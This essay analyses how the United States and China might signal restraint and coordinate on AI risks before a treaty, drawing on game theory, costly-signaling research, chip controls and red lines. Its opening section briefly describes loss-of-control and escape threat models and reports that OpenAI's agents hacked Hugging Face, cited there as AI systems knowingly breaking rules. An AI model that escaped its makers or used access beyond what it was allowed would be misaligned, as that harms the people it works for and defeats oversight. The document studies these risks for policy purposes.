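# How states can signal and coordinate on AI risks before a treaty

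## Why states need to coordinate before a treaty exists

Governments that fear each other's artificial intelligence (AI) projects can do a good deal to limit the danger before any binding agreement exists. A government can announce a limit on its program, hold back and see whether a rival does the same, open a line for warning of accidents, or watch the rival's data centers by satellite. The main case is the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, which have no treaty on AI. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, though since that month the White House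 has also used the word for AI in general.

One country's AI program can endanger other countries in four ways. The first is loss of control, which means that people can no longer constrain an AI system whose goals conflict with theirs. A superintelligent system that escaped its makers would threaten their rivals too. Second, the program could give the country a decisive military advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews warnings that advanced AI might cancel an adversary's nuclear deterrent by locating its missile submarines or making a leak-proof missile defense possible, though the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart such efforts. Third, an AI incident could be mistaken for an attack. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which Rendall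 and colleagues cite as evidence that current systems knowingly break rules. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing would have had to guess whether Washington had ordered it. Fourth, third parties could misuse the technology. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists new biological and cyber weapons among the harms that all countries would share.

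### Treaties take years

A treaty, a written agreement that binds states in international law, is the obvious remedy, but history suggests that reaching one would take a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991, and it took effect in 1994, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty against superintelligence that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, after more than a decade of talks in Geneva. Between 1868 and 1938, the leading military powers met over 15 times to discuss limits on weapons. Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that this record shows how much patience even modest results require.

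AI can change greatly while states negotiate a treaty. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computation used to train the largest models doubled about every ten months between 2010 and 2022. If that pace held through a negotiation as long as START's, the largest models at the signing would take roughly 1,800 times as much computation to train as those at the start. By 2026 AI was also speeding up its own development. Rendall and colleagues say that AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. They also report that many people expect, within a decade, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Progress could accelerate again with intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out the research and build their successors without human help.

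Slow drafting also tends to produce rules for outdated technology. Before the First World War, the European powers outlawed poison gas only when it was released by projectiles. Germany then released chlorine from canisters at the Second Battle of Ypres, which the text technically allowed. The model treaty addresses this problem, but only after it is in force. The head of a new international agency could then change the treaty's computing thresholds at once if delay posed a security risk, and the agency's council would have thirty days to approve the change.

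### From tacit agreement to treaty

States have several less formal options. The least formal is tacit agreement, in which each side restrains itself because the other does, with nothing signed or stated jointly. Lamberth and Scharre recount that the United States and the Soviet Union both restrained their deployment of anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs in this way during the Cold War. A tacit agreement can form quickly, but it has no text defining the limit and no procedure for telling an accident from a breach. For example, Britain and Germany began the Second World War with mutual restraint on bombing cities. That restraint collapsed after German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940 and Britain bombed Berlin in reply.

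In a unilateral declaration, a state publicly announces a limit on its own conduct. The United States did this in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review with a statement on human control over nuclear weapons. Other governments could copy the statement but had no obligation to, and a government can withdraw such a statement on its own. Under reciprocal restraint, a state keeps its limit only if its rival does something comparable. The superpowers tried this with nuclear test moratoria.

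In a political pledge, several states publicly make the same commitment without making it legally binding. One example is the Missile Technology Control Regime, which limits exports of certain classes of missiles. Its members share a set of terms, so they can argue about whether a member has broken them.

An executive agreement, in American law, is one the president concludes without the two-thirds Senate vote that the US Constitution requires for treaties. International law still treats it as a binding treaty. One example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules for American and Soviet warships and aircraft operating near each other. Executive agreements lack the domestic backing of a Senate vote, and a later president may find them easier to abandon. START had that backing and set precise limits, including a ceiling of 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads on each side, but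 it took a long time to complete.

Lamberth and Scharre conclude that the legal status of an arms control agreement seems to have little effect on whether it succeeds. States broke binding rules on gas in the First World War, while some informal arrangements have lasted. States usually comply because they fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind. Lamberth and Scharre draw on James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that reciprocity was the key to compliance with the laws of war and that restraint by one side alone was rare. A written text still helps each side know what the other expects. But if compliance depends mostly on reciprocity, states can start coordinating before they have a text, provided that each has some reason to think the other will reciprocate.

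### The problem of private preferences

That proviso is hard to meet because a government knows how it ranks the possible outcomes of an AI race but can only guess at its rival's ranking. Two simple games show how much depends on that guess. In each game, two states choose whether to restrain their AI programs or to race, without seeing each other's choice. The numbers give the value of each outcome to one state.

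| Outcome for a state | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 |

In the assurance game, a state likes mutual restraint best, but restraint is risky because a state that holds back alone gets nothing. If the rival restrains with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is therefore the better choice when *p* is above two-thirds. A state that is 60 percent sure its rival will restrain expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races. At 70 percent, it expects 2.8 from restraint and 2.7 from racing, so it holds back.

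If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, more than the 4*p* from restraint at every level of confidence. Even a state that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing (5 against 4). In a single round, both states therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 each would get if both held back.

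The two games differ only in a state's payoff for racing alone, which its rival cannot observe. Suppose that Washington has the assurance payoffs and sees a 40 percent chance that Beijing's payoff for racing alone is 5. A Beijing with that payoff will race whatever Washington does, so Washington can be at most 60 percent sure of Chinese restraint. That is less than the two-thirds it needs to choose restraint itself, so Washington races, even if Beijing's payoff is actually 3. Beijing cannot remove the doubt by announcing that its payoff is 3, because a government whose payoff was 5 would announce the same thing in the hope of racing alone. Likewise, a Beijing that sincerely prefers mutual restraint will still race if it distrusts Washington.

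States have more reason to show restraint if they play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Suppose each will race forever once the other has cheated. A state that cheats gains 1 in that round (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). If states care about later rounds as much as the present one, cheating brings no net gain when the chance of a further round is at least one in three. But the end must stay uncertain. If both sides know which round is last, they will race in it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they will race in that one too, and so on back to the first round.

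AGI may be such an ending. Abraham and colleagues model its arrival as a one-time event that ends the game and has some probability of happening in each round. Restraint is easier to sustain when that probability is low, when steady development earns good returns in the meantime, and when the prize for coming first is moderate. The threat of future punishment is therefore strongest while AGI looks distant and weak just before it arrives, which is a reason to start early. They add that punishment can deter a state only if its rival can detect cheating.

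### Which game describes AI?

AI strategists disagree over which of the two games states are playing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. They accept two premises held by advocates of racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and put their survival first, and derive three dangers from them. First, a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centers and chip plants before the project is complete. (Others hope that the threat of sabotage would hold states back, a condition known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.) Second, a system strong enough to overwhelm the world's militaries would be a mortal threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. Third, the few people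 in command of such a system could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was meant to defend. Secrecy does not solve the problem, because a rival that can steal the work erases the lead, and one that cannot has more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states that see all this would prefer mutual restraint to racing, and would race only if they expected the other side to. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a state that thinks the chance of its rival also showing restraint is greater than one in nine, which is why they think even imperfect verification would be enough.

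In another example from the same paper, racing is the rational choice. The United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control. Restraint would be the better choice only if Washington were more than 90 percent sure that China would also hold back. The threshold was one-ninth in the table of payoffs, and the difference comes entirely from the value placed on a safe victory. In the table, a safe victory is far worse than mutual restraint, while in the example it is just as good. So the trust dilemma is a real possibility, but the term alone gives little indication of how much trust states would need.

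Those who favor racing think a decisive lead is worth the risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control equilibrium around superintelligence would be extremely unstable because "breakout" would be too easy and too rewarding. He also argued that a healthy lead would make the world safer, since the leader could use part of it to get safety right. Hunter Ash, in a 2026 post quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, argues that the nuclear analogy fails. A state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but on the pessimists' own view, building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so a state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence works only if the probability of catastrophe is well above 50 percent.

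*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies that the case for restraint depends on both the probability of catastrophe and how bad catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win. Ash's 50 percent is the right threshold only if the two are equal in size. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, mutual restraint becomes stable at a probability of 10 percent. This is correct, but stability is a weak property. On the post's own assumptions, a state that puts the risk at exactly 10 percent would have to be certain that its rival would hold back before restraint paid off. At 15 percent it would need to be about 63 percent sure, and at 20 percent about 44 percent. A modest increase in leaders' estimates of the risk therefore greatly reduces how much they need to trust their rival.

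In more elaborate models too, the type of game states face depends on the inputs. Abraham and colleagues find a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared loss from a riskier AGI, and a coordination game when the loss is larger. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that risks which accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and vary how bad states consider that catastrophe to be. For two evenly matched states, with a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is feasible, their formulas make racing the only stable outcome until catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and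 about 8.9 times, the states are in an assurance game. Above that, each would stop even if the other carried on. When one state is ahead, the leader may pause out of caution while the laggard races to overtake it. Diplomatic reassurance would not prevent this, because the laggard prefers to race.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments have come to take the danger more seriously, and point to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up from 2023. Rendall and colleagues are less reassured by American policy since then. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned, meaning that it would pursue the goals people intend. This also weakens Aschenbrenner's argument, since a lead improves safety only if the leading country chooses to use it for that purpose. Rendall and colleagues note that he also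 assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without launching a preventive war. Specialists remain split. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI could enhance strategic stability, while Miles Brundage warns that unbridled competition invites disaster.

Evidence about China's preferences is thin. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and American opponents of a moratorium cite it as proof that China would not stop. But a company's plan is weak evidence of what the Chinese state would do if it trusted Washington to hold back. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence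 first. They also warn that China may feel compelled to try if the belief that there is a race spreads, and that both countries could then end up racing because each had misjudged the other.

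## What makes a signal believable

Washington and Beijing must each infer the other's preferences from what it says and does, but much of this is uninformative because any government would say or do the same. *Cheap talk* is a statement that a state loses nothing by making, so an insincere state would make it too. A *costly signal* is a statement or action that a state would be less likely to choose if it were insincere, because of what it would lose.

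A signal's credibility depends on what an insincere state would lose by sending it. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that an honest state may lose nothing. For example, a government that accepts a penalty for exceeding a limit on its AI program never incurs the penalty if it stays within the limit. Even an expensive gesture reveals nothing if honest and dishonest governments would be equally willing to make it.

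Cheap talk, meaning costless messages, can sometimes be informative. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) describes a classic model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in which such messages can be more precise when the interests of speaker and listener are closer. A warning about a flaw that lets AI systems escape control could therefore be believable, since both governments would want the flaw fixed. A promise of restraint is harder to believe, because a state that has already decided to race would make it too. Even in the assurance game, such a state wants its rival to hold back, since racing alone is worth 3 to it and a two-sided race only 2.

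### How far a signal should move beliefs

Bayes' rule shows how much a signal should change a government's mind. Suppose Washington sees a 40 percent chance that Beijing prefers mutual restraint, and Beijing then announces that it favors limits on AI. Washington thinks 95 percent of governments that prefer restraint would say this, but so would 90 percent of those that don't. Out of 1,000 possible rivals, 400 prefer restraint, and 380 of those would make the statement. Of the other 600, 540 would make it. So 380 of the 920 that make the statement prefer restraint, and Washington's estimate should rise from 40 percent to about 41.

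Now suppose Beijing does something that 70 percent of sincere governments would do but only 15 percent of insincere ones would. That leaves 280 sincere governments and 90 insincere ones, so the belief that Beijing is sincere rises to about 76 percent, above the two-thirds at which restraint became the better choice in the assurance game.

To raise Washington's confidence that the other state is sincere from 40 percent to two-thirds, a sincere state must be at least three times as likely as an insincere one to send the signal. The ratio is about 1.06 for the statement and 4.7 for the action. If insincere governments notice that the action is persuasive and start to copy it, the ratio falls. Once more than about 23 percent of them take the action, it no longer raises Washington's confidence to two-thirds.

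The same arithmetic shows why governments make statements that hardly anyone believes. Making the statement raises Washington's belief that Beijing is sincere by only one point, but refusing would lower it by fifteen points, to 25 percent, because only 20 of the 400 sincere governments would refuse, compared with 60 of the 600 insincere ones.

Even 76 percent confidence that Beijing is sincere may not be enough, since a sincere Beijing may still race out of distrust. If an insincere Beijing is certain to race, Washington must also be at least 88 percent sure that a sincere Beijing would not. Each government therefore needs to reassure the other. A government also can't simply add up friendly gestures, since a deceiver who makes one may well make them all.

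### Four ways to pay for a signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. A leader who *ties hands* makes a commitment that domestic audiences will punish him for breaking, but he loses nothing if he keeps it. A leader who *sinks costs* spends money at the outset, for example by mobilizing troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

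These two signals differ in when the state incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the state does later. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) combines these two distinctions to identify four types of cost. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four types to AI.

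| Type of cost | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | AI examples from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public policy statement, a vote in an international body, a public commitment to test models |
| Sunk | At once | No | Licensing rules for algorithms, large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later | No | Sustained verification, accounting for the AI chips in data centers |
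| Reducible | At once | Yes, it can recover the cost by keeping its word | More interpretable models, alternative system designs |

Reducible costs are the least familiar of these. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters to show that it is ready to fight. The shelters cost money now but save lives if war comes, so they are worth most to a government that really is ready to fight. Interpretable AI models, whose workings people can inspect, may have a similar effect. They take effort to develop and are more useful to a developer that intends to deploy its systems cautiously than to one that intends to rush.

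Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the scheme to three cases: military AI and autonomy, the US government's promotion of "democratic AI" that respects rights and privacy, and companies' releases of large language models. Promoting democratic AI signaled a strong commitment to certain values, but it had costs that Washington had not necessarily intended, because it risked a breach with partners who do not share those values and exposed the United States to charges of hypocrisy. In the company case, Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another developer had released a similarly capable product. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner count this as an installment cost that showed the company's willingness to avoid a rush. Case studies like these help classify signals, but they cannot measure how much a signal changed a foreign government's beliefs.

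### Which costs would deter a cheat?

The payoffs of the two games suggest that some of these costs are poor evidence of restraint. If its rival holds back, a state with the assurance payoffs gets 4 instead of 2, a gain of 2. A state with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs races alone and gets 5 instead of 2, a gain of 3. If each could win its rival's trust by paying a nonrefundable fee of 2.5, the sincere state would refuse and the insincere one would pay.

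A penalty for racing works much better. The sincere state never incurs it, and any penalty above 1 makes racing alone worth less to the insincere state than the 4 it would get from mutual restraint. The insincere state then also prefers to hold back if its rival does, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about powerful AI. It examines how the United States could make a preventive attack less likely by convincing its adversaries that it would not use such AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive America would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding that attack, so it would match any sunk or installment cost that a peaceful one accepted, wait until it had overwhelming power, and then strike. CSET's example of sustained verification partly avoids this problem, but only because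 inspectors might catch cheating, and the expense of the inspections is by itself weak evidence of peaceful intent.

Tied hands may not make a promise believable, because the prize for breaking it could be so large. If racing alone were worth 50 instead of 5, the penalty would have to exceed 46. Patell and Guest doubt that political punishment could be that severe. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary if the United States came out ahead, and other countries would have little leverage over a state that had already won. The evidence on voters is mixed. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which found that audience costs can make assurances credible. Yoder cites other experiments in which they were weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent.

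A reducible cost does not rely on anyone's willingness to punish. The United States could, for example, place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. The deposit would still have to be worth more than what the United States would gain by breaking the commitment, and governments have little experience with such arrangements.

No payment can guarantee that a government's intentions will stay the same. Officials leave office, and those who remain may become more ambitious once they have the power to dominate. Patell and Guest therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make aggression impossible. For instance, a country might build only AI systems that refuse to assist aggression. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would need proof that the country had no secret system.

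All this assumes the hardest case, in which adversaries are sure that the United States will obtain a decisive advantage. In practice they may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that Washington would use it to destroy them. If Beijing put the chances of these at 30, 50 and 40 percent, each assuming the one before, the chance of all three would be 6 percent. A signal that halved the last figure would cut the combined chance to 3 percent, which might be enough to make a preventive war look like the greater danger. Patell and Guest think several measures together could achieve this, though none would be enough alone.

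### Experiments on how people read signals

Quek tested the four types of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek varied the type and size of the cost attached to the threat. The size was 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

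| Type of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four types, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve. High sunk costs and firmly tied hands did raise credibility, but for installment costs, the difference between no cost and a high cost could have been due to chance. Only reducible costs raised credibility at every step, perhaps because participants could see that X would get its money back by keeping its word.

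These results apply only loosely to AI. Quek asked about threats of war, and people may judge promises of restraint differently. The wording of the questions also mattered, since ratings for a threat without a costly signal ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four experiments. The participants were members of the public, although Quek cites an earlier study in which an elite sample responded to costly signals much as a national sample did. People may also say that a signal impresses them without acting on it. In earlier experimental games, Quek found that players backed down just as often without a sunk-cost signal as with one.

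There is much less evidence on how officials interpret AI events. According to Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, research suggests that in a crisis, national security experts may be less forgiving of an error, such as accidentally shooting down an aircraft, when an AI-directed system makes it than when a person does. They may retaliate to punish the rival for letting a machine make lethal decisions. If so, blaming an incident on AI might calm a rival less than blaming a person.

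### Reassurance through a risky concession

A state can also signal by taking a risk. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) models states that try to reassure each other with costly signals. The signal can be a concession that benefits a state if its rival reciprocates but leaves it exposed if the rival takes advantage. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

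For example, suppose that the states play a trial round before the main one, and each thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other will hold back in the trial. A state with the assurance payoffs would lose only 0.2 by holding back in the trial instead of racing. A state with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs would lose 1.4, seven times as much, because its expected payoff is 3.8 from racing and 2.4 from holding back.

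Suppose also that if a state holds back in the trial, its rival trusts it and holds back in the main round, and that otherwise both race. That trust is worth 2 to the trustworthy state and 3 to the untrustworthy one, as before. If the stakes in the trial are *s* times those in the main round, the trustworthy state will hold back in the trial while 0.2*s* is less than 2, or up to ten times the main stakes. The untrustworthy state will do so only while 1.4*s* is less than 3, or up to about 2.1 times. Only the trustworthy state will make a concession between those two sizes, so the rival can use it to tell which type of state it faces. But if the chance of reciprocation falls below about 29 percent, the untrustworthy state becomes more willing to take the risk than the trustworthy one, and no concession of any size will show that a state is trustworthy.

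The concession has to be twice as large as the main prize because the untrustworthy state expects to get away with its deception later. If the rival would detect four out of five attempts in time to start racing too, deception would be worth only 0.6, and a concession less than half the size of the main prize would be enough. Small concessions are therefore more informative when states can monitor each other. They become less informative as AGI approaches, because a patient cheat may accept many small sacrifices for a very large prize.

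Kydd applies his model to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same. A government planning to attack Western Europe would have been reluctant to give up so many.

Yoder thinks much of the literature makes reassurance look too easy. He argues that it is harder than making a credible threat, partly because concessions also hurt honest states. If the United States slowed its AI program to reassure China, it might become more vulnerable to other countries. Many sincere governments would therefore hesitate, so the signal is weaker evidence of sincerity when one does send it. If only 30 percent of sincere governments in the Bayesian example would take the costly action, instead of 70 percent, Washington's belief would rise to only 57 percent, short of the threshold.

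Rising powers also have trouble showing that their intentions are peaceful, because a weak state has to cooperate with stronger ones whatever its long-term aims. A hostile state has a special reason to cooperate, since open hostility might provoke others into stopping its rise. Yoder uses this to explain why American observers struggled to judge China's intentions in the early 2000s. China had not yet done much to challenge the international order, but it would have behaved the same way if it planned to challenge that order later.

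### Would a cheat also call for arms control?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this argument about Chinese diplomacy today in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They contend that China wants AI arms control for two reasons. The first is that it intends to cheat. American courts would enforce the rules in the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed them. The second is that China is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up.

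Dodge and Hochberg also point to a contrast in China's behavior. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, but that November Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. They conclude that the United States should deny advanced AI to China as broadly as possible and move as quickly as it can.

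Dodge and Hochberg rightly say that China's calls for regulation are poor evidence of good faith, but they are equally poor evidence of bad faith if sincere and insincere governments would both make them. The case for bad faith has to rest on China's record. Dodge and Hochberg cite its evasion of trade agreements, along with German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control treaties. Only the first concerns China, and a government that cheats on trade might be more careful with a technology that could escape its control. Still, their point about enforcement is strong. If nobody monitored an agreement, an open society with independent courts would find it much harder to cheat than a one-party state would.

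Their second reason depends on the first. If both countries froze their AI programs at current levels, China would lock itself into second place by complying and could gain only by cheating, so its willingness to accept a verified freeze would reveal a good deal. Its willingness to accept a common ceiling above its current level would reveal little, because it could catch up without cheating while the United States waited.

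Xiao Qian, writing for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, sees a security dilemma instead. This is the political scientist John Herz's 1950 term for a situation in which states make each other less secure by trying to protect themselves. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) describes how Washington has tightened export controls, restricted technology transfers and placed Chinese firms on a trade blacklist in the name of national security. China sees these measures as an attempt to contain its AI development and preserve American hegemony. Each side's precautions then make the other more suspicious. Xiao's article is itself a statement that an insincere China could make just as easily, so it deserves the same skepticism as Li's proposal.

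The two readings are hard to tell apart because a China bent on dominance and a China afraid of American dominance would both call for international rules, object to export controls, spy on American companies and build their own chips. Washington could learn more from actions that would set back a China seeking dominance far more than a fearful one. For example, China could let outsiders count the AI chips in its largest data centers. This would expose a secret training program, though even a sincere China might worry about revealing targets to an enemy. China could also accept an agreement that favors the other side. Yoder argues that an arms control agreement is a credible signal only if it does so, since a hostile state would gladly sign one that improved its own position.

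Dodge and Hochberg leave little room for such a test. They write that China will join an AI arms control framework only to the extent that its leaders expect a comparative advantage from it. On that view, even a concession that hurt China would suggest a hidden benefit, and nothing Beijing did could change an American's mind. Beijing would also learn little about American aims from their policy of cutting off China's access to AI. The United States could adopt that policy whether it wanted only security or dominance, and Beijing would probably assume it wanted dominance.

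### Chip controls before a friendly summit

The United States sent China conflicting signals in November 2026. On November 16, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The restrictions also covered chips in overseas data centers where Chinese organizations can rent computing power. Three days later, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen.

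The meeting was warm. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump called Xi his friend and said they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That assurance depends on both men staying in power, and Trump will leave office in January 2029, so it does not settle what Patell and Guest describe as the problem of changing intentions.

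Beijing had reason to give the chip controls more weight than the friendly words, because the controls cost American companies sales and the words cost nothing. But a costly action is informative only if some kinds of government are more likely than others to take it, and Washington could have several motives for tightening the controls. It might want to deny chips to the Chinese military, keep its lead in AI or gain leverage in trade talks. Yoder notes that such ambiguity makes reassurance especially difficult, because a hostile state will claim that its unfriendly acts concern some minor issue.

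Suppose Beijing starts with a 40 percent belief that Washington sincerely prefers mutual restraint. It expects 60 percent of sincere American governments to tighten chip controls, compared with 90 percent of insincere ones. If Washington tightens controls, Beijing's belief should fall to about 31 percent, which is a real setback but far from proof of hostility. The estimate also depends on how Washington explains itself. After the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. He presented this as self-protection, but a Chinese official could easily take it as confirmation that Washington wants permanent superiority.

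The controls may also become less useful as a bargaining tool. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license, and that Chinese customers had ordered few of them while the country tried to develop its own. If China no longer wants the chips, an American offer to sell more would be a weaker concession.

### Companies as a source of noise

Private companies make these signals harder to read, because a rival may mistake their decisions for government policy. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go. These writers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power, although DeepMind was a London company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

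Company spending can mislead in the same way. In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure partnership between OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. Because the president announced it, a foreign analyst could reasonably have read the plan as a national commitment. Yet Dodge and Hochberg report that investment has lagged well behind the announcement.

American analysts make similar inferences about China. In the same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an inexpensive AI model that anyone could download, and Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in one day. Dodge and Hochberg treat such releases as part of a Chinese strategy to damage the economics of leading American companies. But a company might release the same model simply to win users.

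A rival would be wrong to ignore companies altogether, because governments sometimes direct them. The Pentagon has awarded AI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and the company temporarily withdrew them from public release. A Chinese observer could conclude that Washington controls its AI companies when it chooses to, and therefore approves of whatever it lets them do.

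This confusion can weaken a good signal. Suppose that American developers pause work on their largest models. Beijing starts out 40 percent confident that Washington is sincere, and thinks that 70 percent of sincere governments and 15 percent of insincere ones would order such a pause. If Beijing knew that Washington had ordered it, its confidence would rise to 76 percent. If it saw a 50 percent chance that the companies would have paused anyway for commercial reasons, its confidence would rise to only about 50 percent. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* suggests that governments and companies coordinate what they say and do, which would be a partial remedy. A public order from Washington, followed by a pause at every major developer, would be much harder to mistake for a business decision.

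## What counts as a red line on AI

A state draws a red line when it says, or lets others infer, that it will respond if someone crosses a certain threshold. The response might be a protest, sanctions or an attack. By drawing a red line, a state tells its rival what not to do, whereas by pausing its own AI projects it signals what it will do itself.

People also use "red line" for norms, legal bans and companies' safety thresholds, which work differently. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, such as that armies will not use poison gas. A state that breaks a norm loses standing, but no particular government has committed to responding. A legal ban is enforced by courts or regulators against those under their authority. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, but no court has authority over both the US and Chinese governments.

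A company's safety threshold is a level of capability or risk at which the company has promised to add safeguards or stop. At the 2024 Seoul summit, leading AI developers committed to publish such thresholds. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes them as one of the few mechanisms that might lead a company to withhold a model. OpenAI, for example, has said it would halt further development of a model with a critical level of cyber-offense ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. But CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) points out that companies set, measure and judge these limits themselves. A foreign government has no say in them and cannot be sure they will last.

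### Three tests

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organization that wants states to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for deterrence, drawing on the political scientist Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*. Three of them concern the red line itself:

- The rival cannot reach the feared outcome without crossing the line.
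- The state that drew the line can observe a crossing.
- That state can communicate the line clearly.

The other four concern the threat behind the line, including whether the rival believes it.

MIRI's example is the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The United States has deliberately left unclear whether it would fight, but the act it wants to prevent is clear. An invasion fleet would be hard to hide, and a landing would plainly be an invasion. The line is weaker on the remaining test, because China might gain control of the island through a blockade or a series of smaller moves. MIRI calls this "salami slicing", advancing in steps so small that none clearly crosses the line.

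If a state draws a red line close to the outcome it fears, it may have no time to respond once the line is crossed. Drawing the line earlier allows more time but also prohibits many harmless activities, which gives the rival more reason to reject it.

### Why "none" holds better than "some"

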